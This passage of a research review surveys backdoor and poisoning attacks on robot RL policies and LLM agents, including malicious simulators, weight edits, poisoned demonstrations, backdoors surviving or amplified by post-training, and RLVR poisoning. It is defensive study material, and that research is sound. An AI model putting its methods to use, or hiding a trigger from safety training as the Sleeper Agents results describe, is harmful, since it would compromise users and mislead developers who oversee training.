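| 5%, worst predicted | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 |
| 10%, worst predicted | 2,382 | 213 | 1,100 |

Carefully choosing which records to poison made the attack far more damaging while barely reducing performance when the trigger was absent. But the robot mostly withstood the attack when the trigger appeared half as often, and doubling the amount of poisoned data noticeably hurt performance even without the trigger.

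The same study shows why triggered states must stay separate from clean ones. When the researchers set the sensor reading to its median value instead, a hopping robot's clean reward fell from 1,941 to 978. Median readings are common in normal operation, so the policy apparently confused ordinary states with triggered ones. Making a trigger harder to notice brings triggered states closer to clean ones, and the theorems no longer apply if the two overlap.

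*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that combines several of these ideas. It hides triggers in the parts of the input where changes are least noticeable, poisons only the most influential steps, and keeps the false rewards consistent with the learner's value estimates. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in 12 Atari games without reducing normal performance.

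### When clean performance and attack success compete

In the idealised poisoned MDP, an attacker can achieve both aims without a trade-off, but this is harder in real training. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 14,664 combinations of tasks, attacks (including TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets) and training methods. They found that backdoor attacks made training much less stable, and that the result depended on the developer's routine choices.

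The study focuses on techniques that keep a network able to learn over long periods. Most of them weakened the backdoors, especially when the attacker added the backdoor to a policy that had already finished training. Limiting the size of the network's weights, for example, reduced attack success by 17% on average but also reduced clean performance by 20%. One technique, which steers training towards solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, strengthened the backdoors instead. In simulated robot tasks, it raised attack success from 17.8% to 32.6% and also improved clean performance. Even 32.6% is far below the 100% in the SleeperNets experiments.

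Physical robots add a further difficulty for the attacker, because a printed patch on the floor changes what the camera sees but not the readings from other sensors. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser range finder. They poisoned 5% of the training steps, then measured how often the robot carried out the target behaviour after seeing the patch, and how often it reached its goal without a collision when there was no patch.

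| Attack | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| Varied patches (DGBA) | 83.5% | 89.1% |

The paper's own attack, DGBA, trains the policy on many versions of the patch so that the response doesn't depend on one exact combination of image and range readings. With a single fixed patch, its success fell to 43.4%. The comparison favours DGBA somewhat, because its training also pushes the policy directly towards the target behaviour, which an attacker can't do by altering data alone. Poisoning 15% of the steps raised attack success to 89.4% but cut clean success to 81.6%.

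### When a test with the trigger also finds nothing

Even an owner who knows the trigger and tests for it can miss the backdoor described in *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The attacker contributes two batches of records to a shared dataset. Both contain the trigger and show high rewards, but one pairs the trigger with harmful actions and the other with normal ones. Because the batches have opposing effects, a policy trained on both responds only weakly to the trigger.

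After the test, the attacker asks the data provider to delete the batch with normal actions, as privacy rules may allow. The provider retrains the policy without that batch or otherwise removes its influence, and the policy then acts on the harmful association. The initial suppression didn't always work. In one configuration, the trigger already reduced the reward by 26% before any deletion, a drop that a test could well detect. The attack also depends on the provider deleting one batch at the contributor's request and keeping the other.

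## What access does someone need to plant a backdoor?

The SleeperNets attacker has to break into the training machine, which few outsiders could do. But developers rely on other people's simulators, software libraries, pretrained models and demonstrations, and researchers have planted backdoors through each of these. The attacker usually also needs a way to present the trigger once the policy is in use.

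### Rewriting stored experience

Q-Incept, the 2025 attack by Rathbun and colleagues that keeps rewards within their normal range, needs as much access as SleeperNets. In both attacks, the attacker edits the record of an episode after it ends, and so can see how each action turned out before choosing which steps to change.

Some earlier attackers could also override the learner's actions during an episode. Rathbun and colleagues show that this doesn't raise the value of the target action. Forcing the vehicle to speed on ice whenever the roadside sign is in view gives it more experience of speeding, including ending up in the ditch, but doesn't increase the reward for speeding. Relabelling a safe slow step as a fast one makes speeding appear more rewarding. In a network-defence task, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with relabelled actions and less than 5% of the time without them.

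The attacker trains a separate value network on the same experience to find the steps that turned out well. The attacker also adds the trigger to steps that turned out badly but leaves their original actions unchanged, so that ignoring the trigger appears to lead to bad outcomes.

The attack altered only 0.1% to 0.3% of the steps in the five tasks where it always succeeded. In the network-defence task it needed 1%, and at 0.5% its success rate was only 31%. Highway Merge was the hardest task to attack, even with 10% of the steps poisoned. The researchers suggest that this is partly because its rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't penalise the agent for failing to take the attacker's chosen action. If they are right, a task's design can make a backdoor harder to plant.

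### Supplying the simulator

Robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take an action and return the next state. The user's own code often calculates the reward. Someone who distributes a malicious simulator may therefore be unable to see or change the rewards, and may not know what task the user is training for. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes an attack called Daze that works under these conditions.

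Daze works because acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any task. Every so often, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the policy takes any action other than the target action, the simulator replaces the policy's choices with random actions for a while, which leads to a spell of bad results. If the policy takes the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the policy choose again without moving the simulated world forward, so the policy loses nothing by obeying the trigger.

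Suppose the vehicle is on ice, the discount factor is 0.9 and the target action is going fast. If the vehicle goes slow when the sign appears, a coin toss determines its speed for each of the next eight steps. Those steps, followed by slow driving, are worth 8.28. If it chooses to go fast, the sign disappears and it can drive slowly as usual, which is worth 10. The simulator never carries out the fast step, so the vehicle never experiences the danger in training. After deployment, nothing intercepts the action, and the vehicle speeds on ice.

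The paper proves that any optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is also optimal in the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. In practice, the attack should still work if random actions do harm at some point during the spell, even if they are harmless at first.

For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the length of the spell depends on how far the chosen action is from the target, so the learner gets feedback on which actions are closer. The attack succeeded 40% of the time in Hopper with the shortest spells tested and 96% with the longest.

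The table shows the main results for three simulated control tasks, where the trigger appears on 1% of training steps. An action counts as a success if every component is within 0.2 of the target.

| Task | Attack success | Clean return with backdoor | Clean return without poisoning | Further steps under random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 | 0.3% |
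| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.19% |

The backdoor had little effect on clean performance. But the 1% figure understates the tampering, because Daze interfered with about 3% of the steps in HalfCheetah, counting the random actions. The trigger was an artificial flag added to the observation, which separates triggered states from clean ones perfectly and has no physical counterpart.

Versions of SleeperNets and TrojDRL succeeded between 0% and 66% of the time in these tasks, despite having access to the rewards. The researchers had to adapt both attacks to continuous actions themselves, so a better adaptation might narrow the gap. In four Atari games, where the attacks needed no adaptation, Daze succeeded 98% to 100% of the time and did about as well as SleeperNets and Q-Incept.

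The researchers then moved two backdoored policies onto physical robots with depth cameras. A TurtleBot2 had to wait for another robot before crossing an intersection, and a Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a foam plus sign hanging from the ceiling. When it was in view, the TurtleBot2 drove into the other robot, and the Fetch turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

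As far as the researchers know, these were the first demonstrations of a reinforcement-learning backdoor on real robots, but they don't establish how often the attack works outside simulation. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% for the two tasks come from simulation. The hardware evidence consists of videos and recordings of the robots' speeds in a few runs. The real rooms also closely matched the simulated ones, with flat walls to hide any background objects.

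Supplying a simulator is a more plausible route than breaking into a training machine, but the attacker still has to persuade a developer to use it. Users can inspect the code of an open-source simulator, but they may find it harder to notice the attack from the training data, because robotics developers often add random disturbances to images and actions to prepare a policy for the real world.

### Supplying a component or a finished model

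*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) looks at two other things developers commonly download. Its TrojanentRL attack tampers with the rollout buffer, the software component that holds fresh experience until the learner uses it. The altered buffer changes observations and rewards when it detects a small white patch in the corner of the image. If the developer retrains from scratch with the same buffer, the buffer plants the backdoor in the new policy too.

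InfrectroRL changes the weights of a trained policy, with no further training and no data. The attacker turns one neuron in each layer into part of a switch. The first neuron responds only to the area of the image where the trigger will appear, and the later ones pass its signal on until it overrides every action except the target. Without the trigger, the switch stays off and the policy acts like the original with a few neurons missing. For a simple network with one hidden layer, Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on how much the missing neurons can reduce clean performance. The limit is smaller when those neurons had little influence.

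They tested both attacks on six Atari games. Each cell in the table gives attack success, then the clean score as a percentage of an unpoisoned policy's score. Success is the share of actions that match the target while the trigger is present.

| Game | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.2% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% |
| Breakout | 29.9% / 97.8% | 99.9% / 100% |
| Q*bert | 31.3% / 89.5% | 100% / 85.2% |
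| Space Invaders | 23.5% / 98.0% | 100% / 100% |
| Seaquest | 96.7% / 75.8% | 100% / 87.3% |
| Beam Rider | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 94.4% |

TrojanentRL had little control over the policy in three of the games. Breakout has four actions, so a player acting at random would match the target 25% of the time. The trigger still lowered the score by 41% in Breakout and 78% in Space Invaders, so the backdoor disrupted play without producing the chosen action. InfrectroRL gave almost complete control in every game, but an owner who knew the original policy's usual score might notice the lower scores in Q*bert and Seaquest.

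An attacker could upload an altered policy to a public repository under a name similar to the original's. Vyas and colleagues cite real supply-chain attacks, including one in which a malicious package called torchtriton reached users of PyTorch's nightly builds. This shows that developers do install tampered components, although the package contained ordinary malware rather than a backdoored policy.

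### Letting an opponent give the signal

In a competitive game, an attacker may be able to trigger a backdoor through its own moves, without adding anything to the scene. In BACKDOORL, an attack from 2021, the victim played normally until its opponent made a particular series of moves, so the attacker only had to play against it. Planting the backdoor took far more access. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes BACKDOORL as assuming complete control over the training process.

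### Robot policies that learn from demonstrations

Vision-language-action models take in camera images, a written instruction and often readings of the robot's joint positions. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of the tasks they want it to perform. This is imitation learning, so there are no rewards for an attacker to falsify, but someone who supplies demonstrations can include some that pair the trigger with the wrong movements.

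*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly unusual starting position of the robot's arm as the trigger. The attacker can alter the training data but doesn't know which model the victim will use, so they test candidate poses on a substitute model to find one that it can learn to recognise but that still looks natural. The attacker reverses every recorded movement in the poisoned demonstrations.

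The researchers tested five models on five tasks with a real SO-101 arm, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg. With 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, attack success ranged from 89.5% to 98.3%, and success at the normal task fell by less than four percentage points. But any failure at the task counted as a successful attack, and some models often failed anyway. One unpoisoned model completed pick-and-place only 80% of the time. The main results also don't include unpoisoned models starting from the trigger pose, so it's unclear how many failures the pose would cause without a backdoor.

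Making a robot complete a task of the attacker's choice is harder, because the policy has to keep following the wrong goal while it reaches for, grasps, carries and places an object. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations. They aimed to make the robot ignore its instruction whenever a particular object was present and put that object on a plate instead.

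The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks. It includes GoBA, an earlier attack that adds poisoned demonstrations to ordinary training, at the same 1% rate. The figures for unpoisoned models come from other publications, whose test conditions may differ.

| Model | Normal task, unpoisoned | Normal task, new backdoor | Attacker's task, new backdoor | Attacker's task, GoBA | Normal task failed when triggered, GoBA |
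|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 7.7% | 94.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 17.2% | 79.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.1% | 78.3% | 13.3% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 80.3% | 13.9% | 73.9% |

At this poisoning rate, GoBA usually stopped the robot from doing its job but rarely made it complete the attacker's task. The robot nearly always moved towards the trigger object but failed later.

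The new attack gets its extra control through greater access. The attacker uses the model's internals to optimise the trigger object's texture, size and position, and also runs the fine-tuning, using separate updates for clean and poisoned demonstrations so that the clean ones don't cancel out the backdoor. In one set of tasks, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with both techniques, 69% with the optimised object but ordinary shared updates, and 20% with an unoptimised object. The 69% result suggests that an attacker with a copy of the base model might often succeed by supplying demonstrations alone, but this needs testing with the victim controlling the training.

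A policy for a real six-jointed arm was trained on 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. The two poisoned demonstrations per task were enough to make the robot complete the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials with the trigger. Without the trigger, it completed its normal task in 48 of 80 trials, while an unpoisoned policy managed only 50 of 80.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) adds a way to suppress the harmful behaviour. Its poisoned demonstrations combine altered joint readings with one of two code words in the instruction. Demonstrations with the first word show a harmful action, and those with the second show the normal action. The attacker can therefore use the second word to turn off the harmful behaviour while the physical trigger stays in place. A more elaborate version also requires a pattern in the camera image.

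With 20% of the demonstrations poisoned, these two attacks succeeded 63% to 71% of the time on data from an SO-100 arm, but 0% of the time when the suppressing word was present. The policies completed 83% to 91% of clean tasks. On the larger OpenVLA model in simulation, the attacks succeeded 24% to 50% of the time, and the suppressing word still blocked them almost every time.

The main success rates come from predictions on 100 recorded frames, where a prediction counted as a success if its first action was close to the harmful one. Syeda and Elmahallawy also show a physical robot switching between the two behaviours, but the robot was following a script, not a trained policy. In the tests on recorded data, the altered joint readings stayed the same throughout an episode, whatever the arm's real position. An attacker who could only set the starting pose couldn't hold the readings constant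 as the arm moved, so the work shows that a model can learn the switch but not yet that anyone could use it on a working robot.

### Inputs the attacker cannot control

Physical triggers usually change only part of what a robot observes. Huang and colleagues, who developed the DGBA attack, say this is why earlier attacks worked poorly on their small wheeled robot. The robot's 36 laser range readings depend on its location, so the policy can receive combinations of image and readings that never appeared in training.

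The gap remained in a repeat of the experiment with a different learning algorithm, where SleeperNets succeeded in 12% of trials and DGBA in 76%. Besides using many versions of the patch, DGBA varies the patch's size, brightness and contrast during training and hides parts of it. Without these variations, DGBA's success rate in the original experiment fell from 84% to 57%.

The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from these tests, since none of them removes the laser readings. Changes in lighting and viewing angle could account for some of the failures but are unlikely to account for all of them, because the earlier attacks had the same kinds of image variation in training and still did badly. DGBA requires control of the fine-tuning as well as the data.

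*State Backdoor* instead uses the robot's pose as the trigger, because the surroundings barely affect it. In three sets of simulated tasks, the pose trigger and two earlier attacks with visible triggers all succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time. On the real arm, the visible triggers worked 36% to 76% of the time, while the pose trigger stayed at about 90% or above. However, the attacker must be able to set the robot's pose, which a passer-by with a printed patch can't do. Guo and colleagues have in mind a maintenance technician, who has permission to touch the robot and resets its joints as part of the job.

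## Do backdoors in language-model agents survive later training?

A game-playing policy is often trained in a single stage, so a backdoor planted during training is still there at the end. A language-model agent is trained in several stages, and an attacker who poisons web pages or a fine-tuning dataset usually has no access to the later ones. In those stages the developer may train the model on many thousands of clean examples, and the attack succeeds only if the backdoor survives this training.

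Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning and uses pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. It has two common forms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model more likely to give the better answer in each pair. The other form trains a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, to raise the language model's score. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the answers. None of these stages includes a search for backdoors, so any removal is a side effect.

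### Early evidence

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then gave the models standard safety training. Some of the models wrote code with security holes when a trigger was present. This behaviour persisted through PPO training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

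The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model not to produce it. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), this training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites these failures as a reason to develop new defences.

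Preference data can also carry a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tampered with preference pairs so that the trained model would comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger word appeared. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, also tampered with preference data, to make a model's answers much longer when a trigger appeared.

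In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that backdoors planted during pretraining could survive fine-tuning and DPO. They tested what chatbots write. Because agents also take actions and are trained further to use tools, three groups of researchers returned to the question in 2026, with seemingly conflicting results.

### A backdoor from pretraining that survived

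Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. They assumed an attacker who can only post documents online and knows nothing about the later stages of training.

The researchers then turned each model into an agent that works at a computer's command line, using only clean data:

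- supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general instructions and safe answers
- DPO on 9,369 preference pairs about safety
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The trigger was either ordinary text that could turn up by itself in a user's request or a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The researchers ran each agent 32 times on about 1,000 new prompts per kind of trigger and checked its output for the command. The table gives averages over three training runs.

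| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users. For a user who encounters the trigger once, the single-try rate applies, and it was still about one in two for the largest model with the ordinary trigger.

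With the rare trigger, the backdoor behaviour appeared at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts, and on those prompts it appeared in roughly one try in six. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of showing the behaviour on each try, about 44% of prompts would have shown it within 32 tries.

Clean training barely weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, the 32-try rate for the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages. Both rates were lower right after pretraining, at 30.2% and 0.4%, because the model did not learn the conversation format used in the test until fine-tuning.

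The behaviour clearly came from the poison, because models trained without it never issued the command. The poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. They did about as well as clean models at ordinary tasks, so a test of ability would not have raised suspicion.

The result depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the documents. A different design, with the same triggers and share of poison, gave the largest model 32-try rates of only 3.2% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites the narrower pattern this design teaches, while the successful design teaches a general association that clean examples don't contradict.

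Chance also affected the results. With the ordinary trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended at rates between 24.4% and 83.5%. The average rate still rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. But those models are far larger, and many go through a mid-training stage on selected data, which this experiment left out.

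### A backdoor from fine-tuning that disappeared

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted their backdoor later. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refused a harmful request. They changed some of these refusals so that the model complied when a trigger was present. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger, judged by inspecting its answers to 250 test questions.

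Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then brought the rate close to zero in every model. The clean pairs never contained the trigger, so training the model to prefer harmless answers in general was enough to suppress the harmful answers that the trigger had produced.

The outcome changed when an attacker also poisoned the preference data by swapping the better and worse answers for prompts that contain the trigger. The table shows results for the smallest model after DPO.

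| Share of refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues present the second and third rows as a comparison between attacks with the same total budget of 1.5%. But the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the two attacks don't use the same number of examples. The attack on the preference data was also already strong by itself.

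The PPO results are a better reason to check the stages together. Poisoning 5% of the pairs used to train the reward model had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Doing both restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest, even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. A developer who tested each dataset separately could conclude that both were harmless.

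The researchers conclude that preference training deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it. Most of their experiments can't establish this, because no clean training separated the poisoned fine-tuning from the poisoned preference training. In one exception, they poisoned the fine-tuning data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not come back, so clean DPO seems to have removed whatever the later attack needed. A backdoor planted during DPO was harder to remove and persisted into PPO, which again used a poisoned reward model.

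### A backdoor that later training strengthened

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite effect in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, but the planted behaviour was to send the user's question to an outside server and use the reply in the answer. An attacker who runs the server can read every question it receives. After fine-tuning, the models sent questions to the server at most 0.2% of the time.

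The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with clean questions and an honest scoring program. The server returned correct answers, so responses that used it scored higher than the model's own attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

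It makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives four responses to a hard question. Three are wrong answers it produced without the server, each with a reward of 0, and the fourth uses the server and gets a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth response has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have −0.58. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced. If the model could already answer the question by itself, all four responses would get the same reward, and using the server would have no advantage.

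| Model | Use of the server before reinforcement learning | Afterwards, on training questions | Afterwards, on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | At most 0.2% | Nearly 100% | About 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | At most 0.2% | About 98% | About 13% |

Three repeat runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 ended lower, at 40% to 65% on training questions, but all showed the same rise. These backdoors had no trigger and could act on any question. The researchers also tested backdoors with a trigger. In those tests, Qwen3-8B used the server on about 30% of new questions that contained the trigger and on none of the others. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and stayed around 7% without it.

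In a further run with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while use of the server rose from 2% to 97%, which fits the explanation that the model was learning to rely on the server. The timing evidence is less clear. Lai and colleagues report that no response used the server during the first 144 steps of training, but also that responses using it began to earn a higher advantage around step 80, which can't be true if both statements describe the same set of responses.

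The server could also change the model's answers when the model wasn't using it. In one test, each server reply recommended a particular brand, and the model copied the recommendation into its answer along with the correct solution. Training reinforced the whole answer, and Qwen3-8B's mentions of the brand on new product questions rose from 7% to 68%. When the server's replies instead contained code with a security flaw, the share of flawed code in the model's answers to new programming questions rose from 6% to 72%. Without poisoned fine-tuning examples, that share stayed at 2%.

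The attack failed in some cases. When the researchers planted a weaker backdoor in Qwen3-8B and repeated the same 600 steps of training, use of the server didn't grow. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occasionally occurs, so it can fail to strengthen a backdoor that the model rarely acts on. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation, which it described as an attempt to make it advertise a product. But it kept sending questions to the server because nothing in the replies looked objectionable.

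The attack also depends on conditions that a developer can change. The model needs internet access during reinforcement learning, and the server has to stay online and give better answers than the model. In these experiments, the server held the correct answer to every training question, which is realistic only if the developer trains on public datasets.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that a backdoor's survival depends on when the attacker plants it and on whether later training penalises, ignores or rewards the behaviour. This is an interpretation of the three studies, none of which tests it directly.

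| Study | Stage of planting | Planted behaviour | Effect of later clean training on that behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests | Penalises it | Close to zero |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Issuing a harmful command | Mostly ignores it | Little change |
| Lai and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Sending questions to an outside server | Rewards it | Large increase |

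When the backdoor is planted can't be the whole explanation, because Sanderson et al. and Lai et al. both poisoned supervised fine-tuning and got opposite results. That difference is easier to explain by what later training rewards. Lai et al. likewise predict that, for their own attack, reinforcement learning would not amplify a behaviour unrelated to reward and would suppress one that reduced reward.

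A comparison between the other two studies is also consistent with this. Both used clean preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of people's judgements of chatbot answers. Pairs that favour harmless answers are directly relevant to whether a model complies with harmful requests, but they have little to do with which command an agent issues during a routine computer task.

But the two studies also differ in other ways. Hu and colleagues ran DPO more gently, with a fifth of the learning rate and batches eight times as large, so their preference training might have left even a backdoor planted during fine-tuning in place. They also used far more poisoned data. Their lowest poisoning rate amounted to 2,500 documents, which implies about 500,000 in the main experiment, whereas Sanderson and colleagues altered at most a few hundred fine-tuning examples.

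*Sleeper Agents* is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Insecure code survived general safety training, as the explanation predicts, since that training wasn't mainly about code. But adversarial training penalised the planted behaviour directly and still didn't reliably remove it. A penalty may work only if the model connects it with the behaviour in general. If the model can distinguish the penalised prompts from the real trigger, it can learn to behave well on those prompts and keep the backdoor for the trigger.

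Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how the attacker trains it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes P-Trojan, an attack that makes the updates that would strengthen the backdoor point in a similar direction to those from clean tasks, so that clean training tends to preserve it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested ordinary backdoors and found that even these sometimes survived further fine-tuning. The outcomes were erasure, partial survival, persistence and "rerouting".

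A direct test would plant the same behaviour in the same model at different stages, then vary only whether later training penalises, ignores or rewards it. Until someone runs this test, a developer can't assume that post-training on clean data will remove a backdoor. A clean test result before reinforcement learning isn't enough either, because the models in the study by Lai and colleagues would have looked almost harmless at that point.

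### Poisoning the final stage

An attacker who can poison the last stage of training doesn't need the backdoor to survive any further training. If that stage is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, the attacker can still supply the questions, even though a program scores the answers. Sanderson and colleagues left this kind of training out of their experiments because it uses no preference labels that an outsider could corrupt.

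Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or programming problems and did not change the scoring program. Each poisoned prompt combined a legitimate problem with a harmful request so that refusing the request also meant losing the reward for the problem. The model sometimes complied by chance, and training reinforced those responses.

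With the trigger present, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 9–25% to 60–76% across five models and three kinds of problem. Training on the clean problems alone left these rates almost unchanged. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe as models trained on clean data, and they scored about as well on ordinary problems.

Guo and colleagues found that backdoors generalised better when implanted by reinforcement learning than by supervised fine-tuning, with 200 poisoned examples each. On requests like those in training, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time after fine-tuning and 68.9% after reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar tasks, including harmful actions by agents, the rates were 38.9% and 81.9%. They attribute the weaker generalisation after fine-tuning to memorisation of particular answers. Their trigger is a long set of instructions, which is easier to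 notice than a short phrase.

Developers also use whole datasets and partly trained models made by others. *Trained to betray*, an article by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) on Microsoft's security blog, describes supply-chain attacks on the post-training of coding agents, in which poisoned datasets or model checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. An attacker who supplies a poisoned checkpoint doesn't need to get documents into someone else's training data, but the backdoor must still survive any training that the recipient adds.

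### Do larger models resist better?

The results of Hu and colleagues and of *Sleeper Agents* suggest that larger models are more likely to keep a backdoor, although they might be expected to learn the intended task more thoroughly and discard a rare, irrelevant association. In the PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, only the smallest model resisted the combined attack.

With poisoned reinforcement learning, by contrast, attacks succeeded less often on larger models. Among three Qwen2.5 models trained on maths problems, attack success fell from 74.4% at 3 billion parameters to 67.1% at 7 billion and 64.3% at 14 billion. The ordering was the same for science and programming problems. These figures measure how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor in the last stage of training, while the other studies measure how well one survives further training. A larger model could be better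 at retaining a rare association and also somewhat harder to push into harmful behaviour.

### Does clean data dilute the poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about the same small number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a simple behaviour, whatever the size of the training corpus. Lai and colleagues cite figures of 100 to 250 examples from this line of work. If the number stays constant, adding clean data does not make the attack harder, even though it lowers the poisoning rate, which researchers usually use to describe attacks.

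Guo and colleagues similarly found that 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. But the number needed depends on the behaviour and the method. Lai and colleagues needed only 9 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor with a trigger in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 30 in Qwen3-8B, because reinforcement learning provided the rest of the training.

Command-line agents seem to need more poison. Hu and colleagues lowered the amount for their largest model, using the rare trigger and one training run at each level. The 32-try rate at the end of training was 20.0% with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. So 2,500 documents left a weak but detectable backdoor. The corpus was the same size throughout, so these runs don't show whether a larger one would require the same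 number of poisoned documents.

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but a copy of the model had written them while instructed to answer everything in German. Every prompt included the same name, which served as the trigger. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that a copy without the instruction had written for prompts without the name. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

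Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model work out what the German goes with. Suppose the model gives one weight to the task of writing number lists and another to the name, and the two weights add up to its tendency to use German. In the poisoned examples the task and the name always occur together, so the data require only that

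task weight + name weight = 1.

The model can satisfy this by putting nearly all the weight on the task, and then the name has little effect on other questions. The clean examples contain the task without the name or any influence from the German instruction, so the task weight must be 0. The name weight must then be 1, so the name triggers German on every question.

In an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, adding clean examples also raised the rate at which a small patch caused the intended error, from 9.8% to 60.5%. The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on poisoned examples of cheating at a task, with a system prompt that asked it to cheat, and measured how often it gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt. The rate was 6.7% with the poisoned examples alone and 15.7% when they made up a fifth of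 the data.

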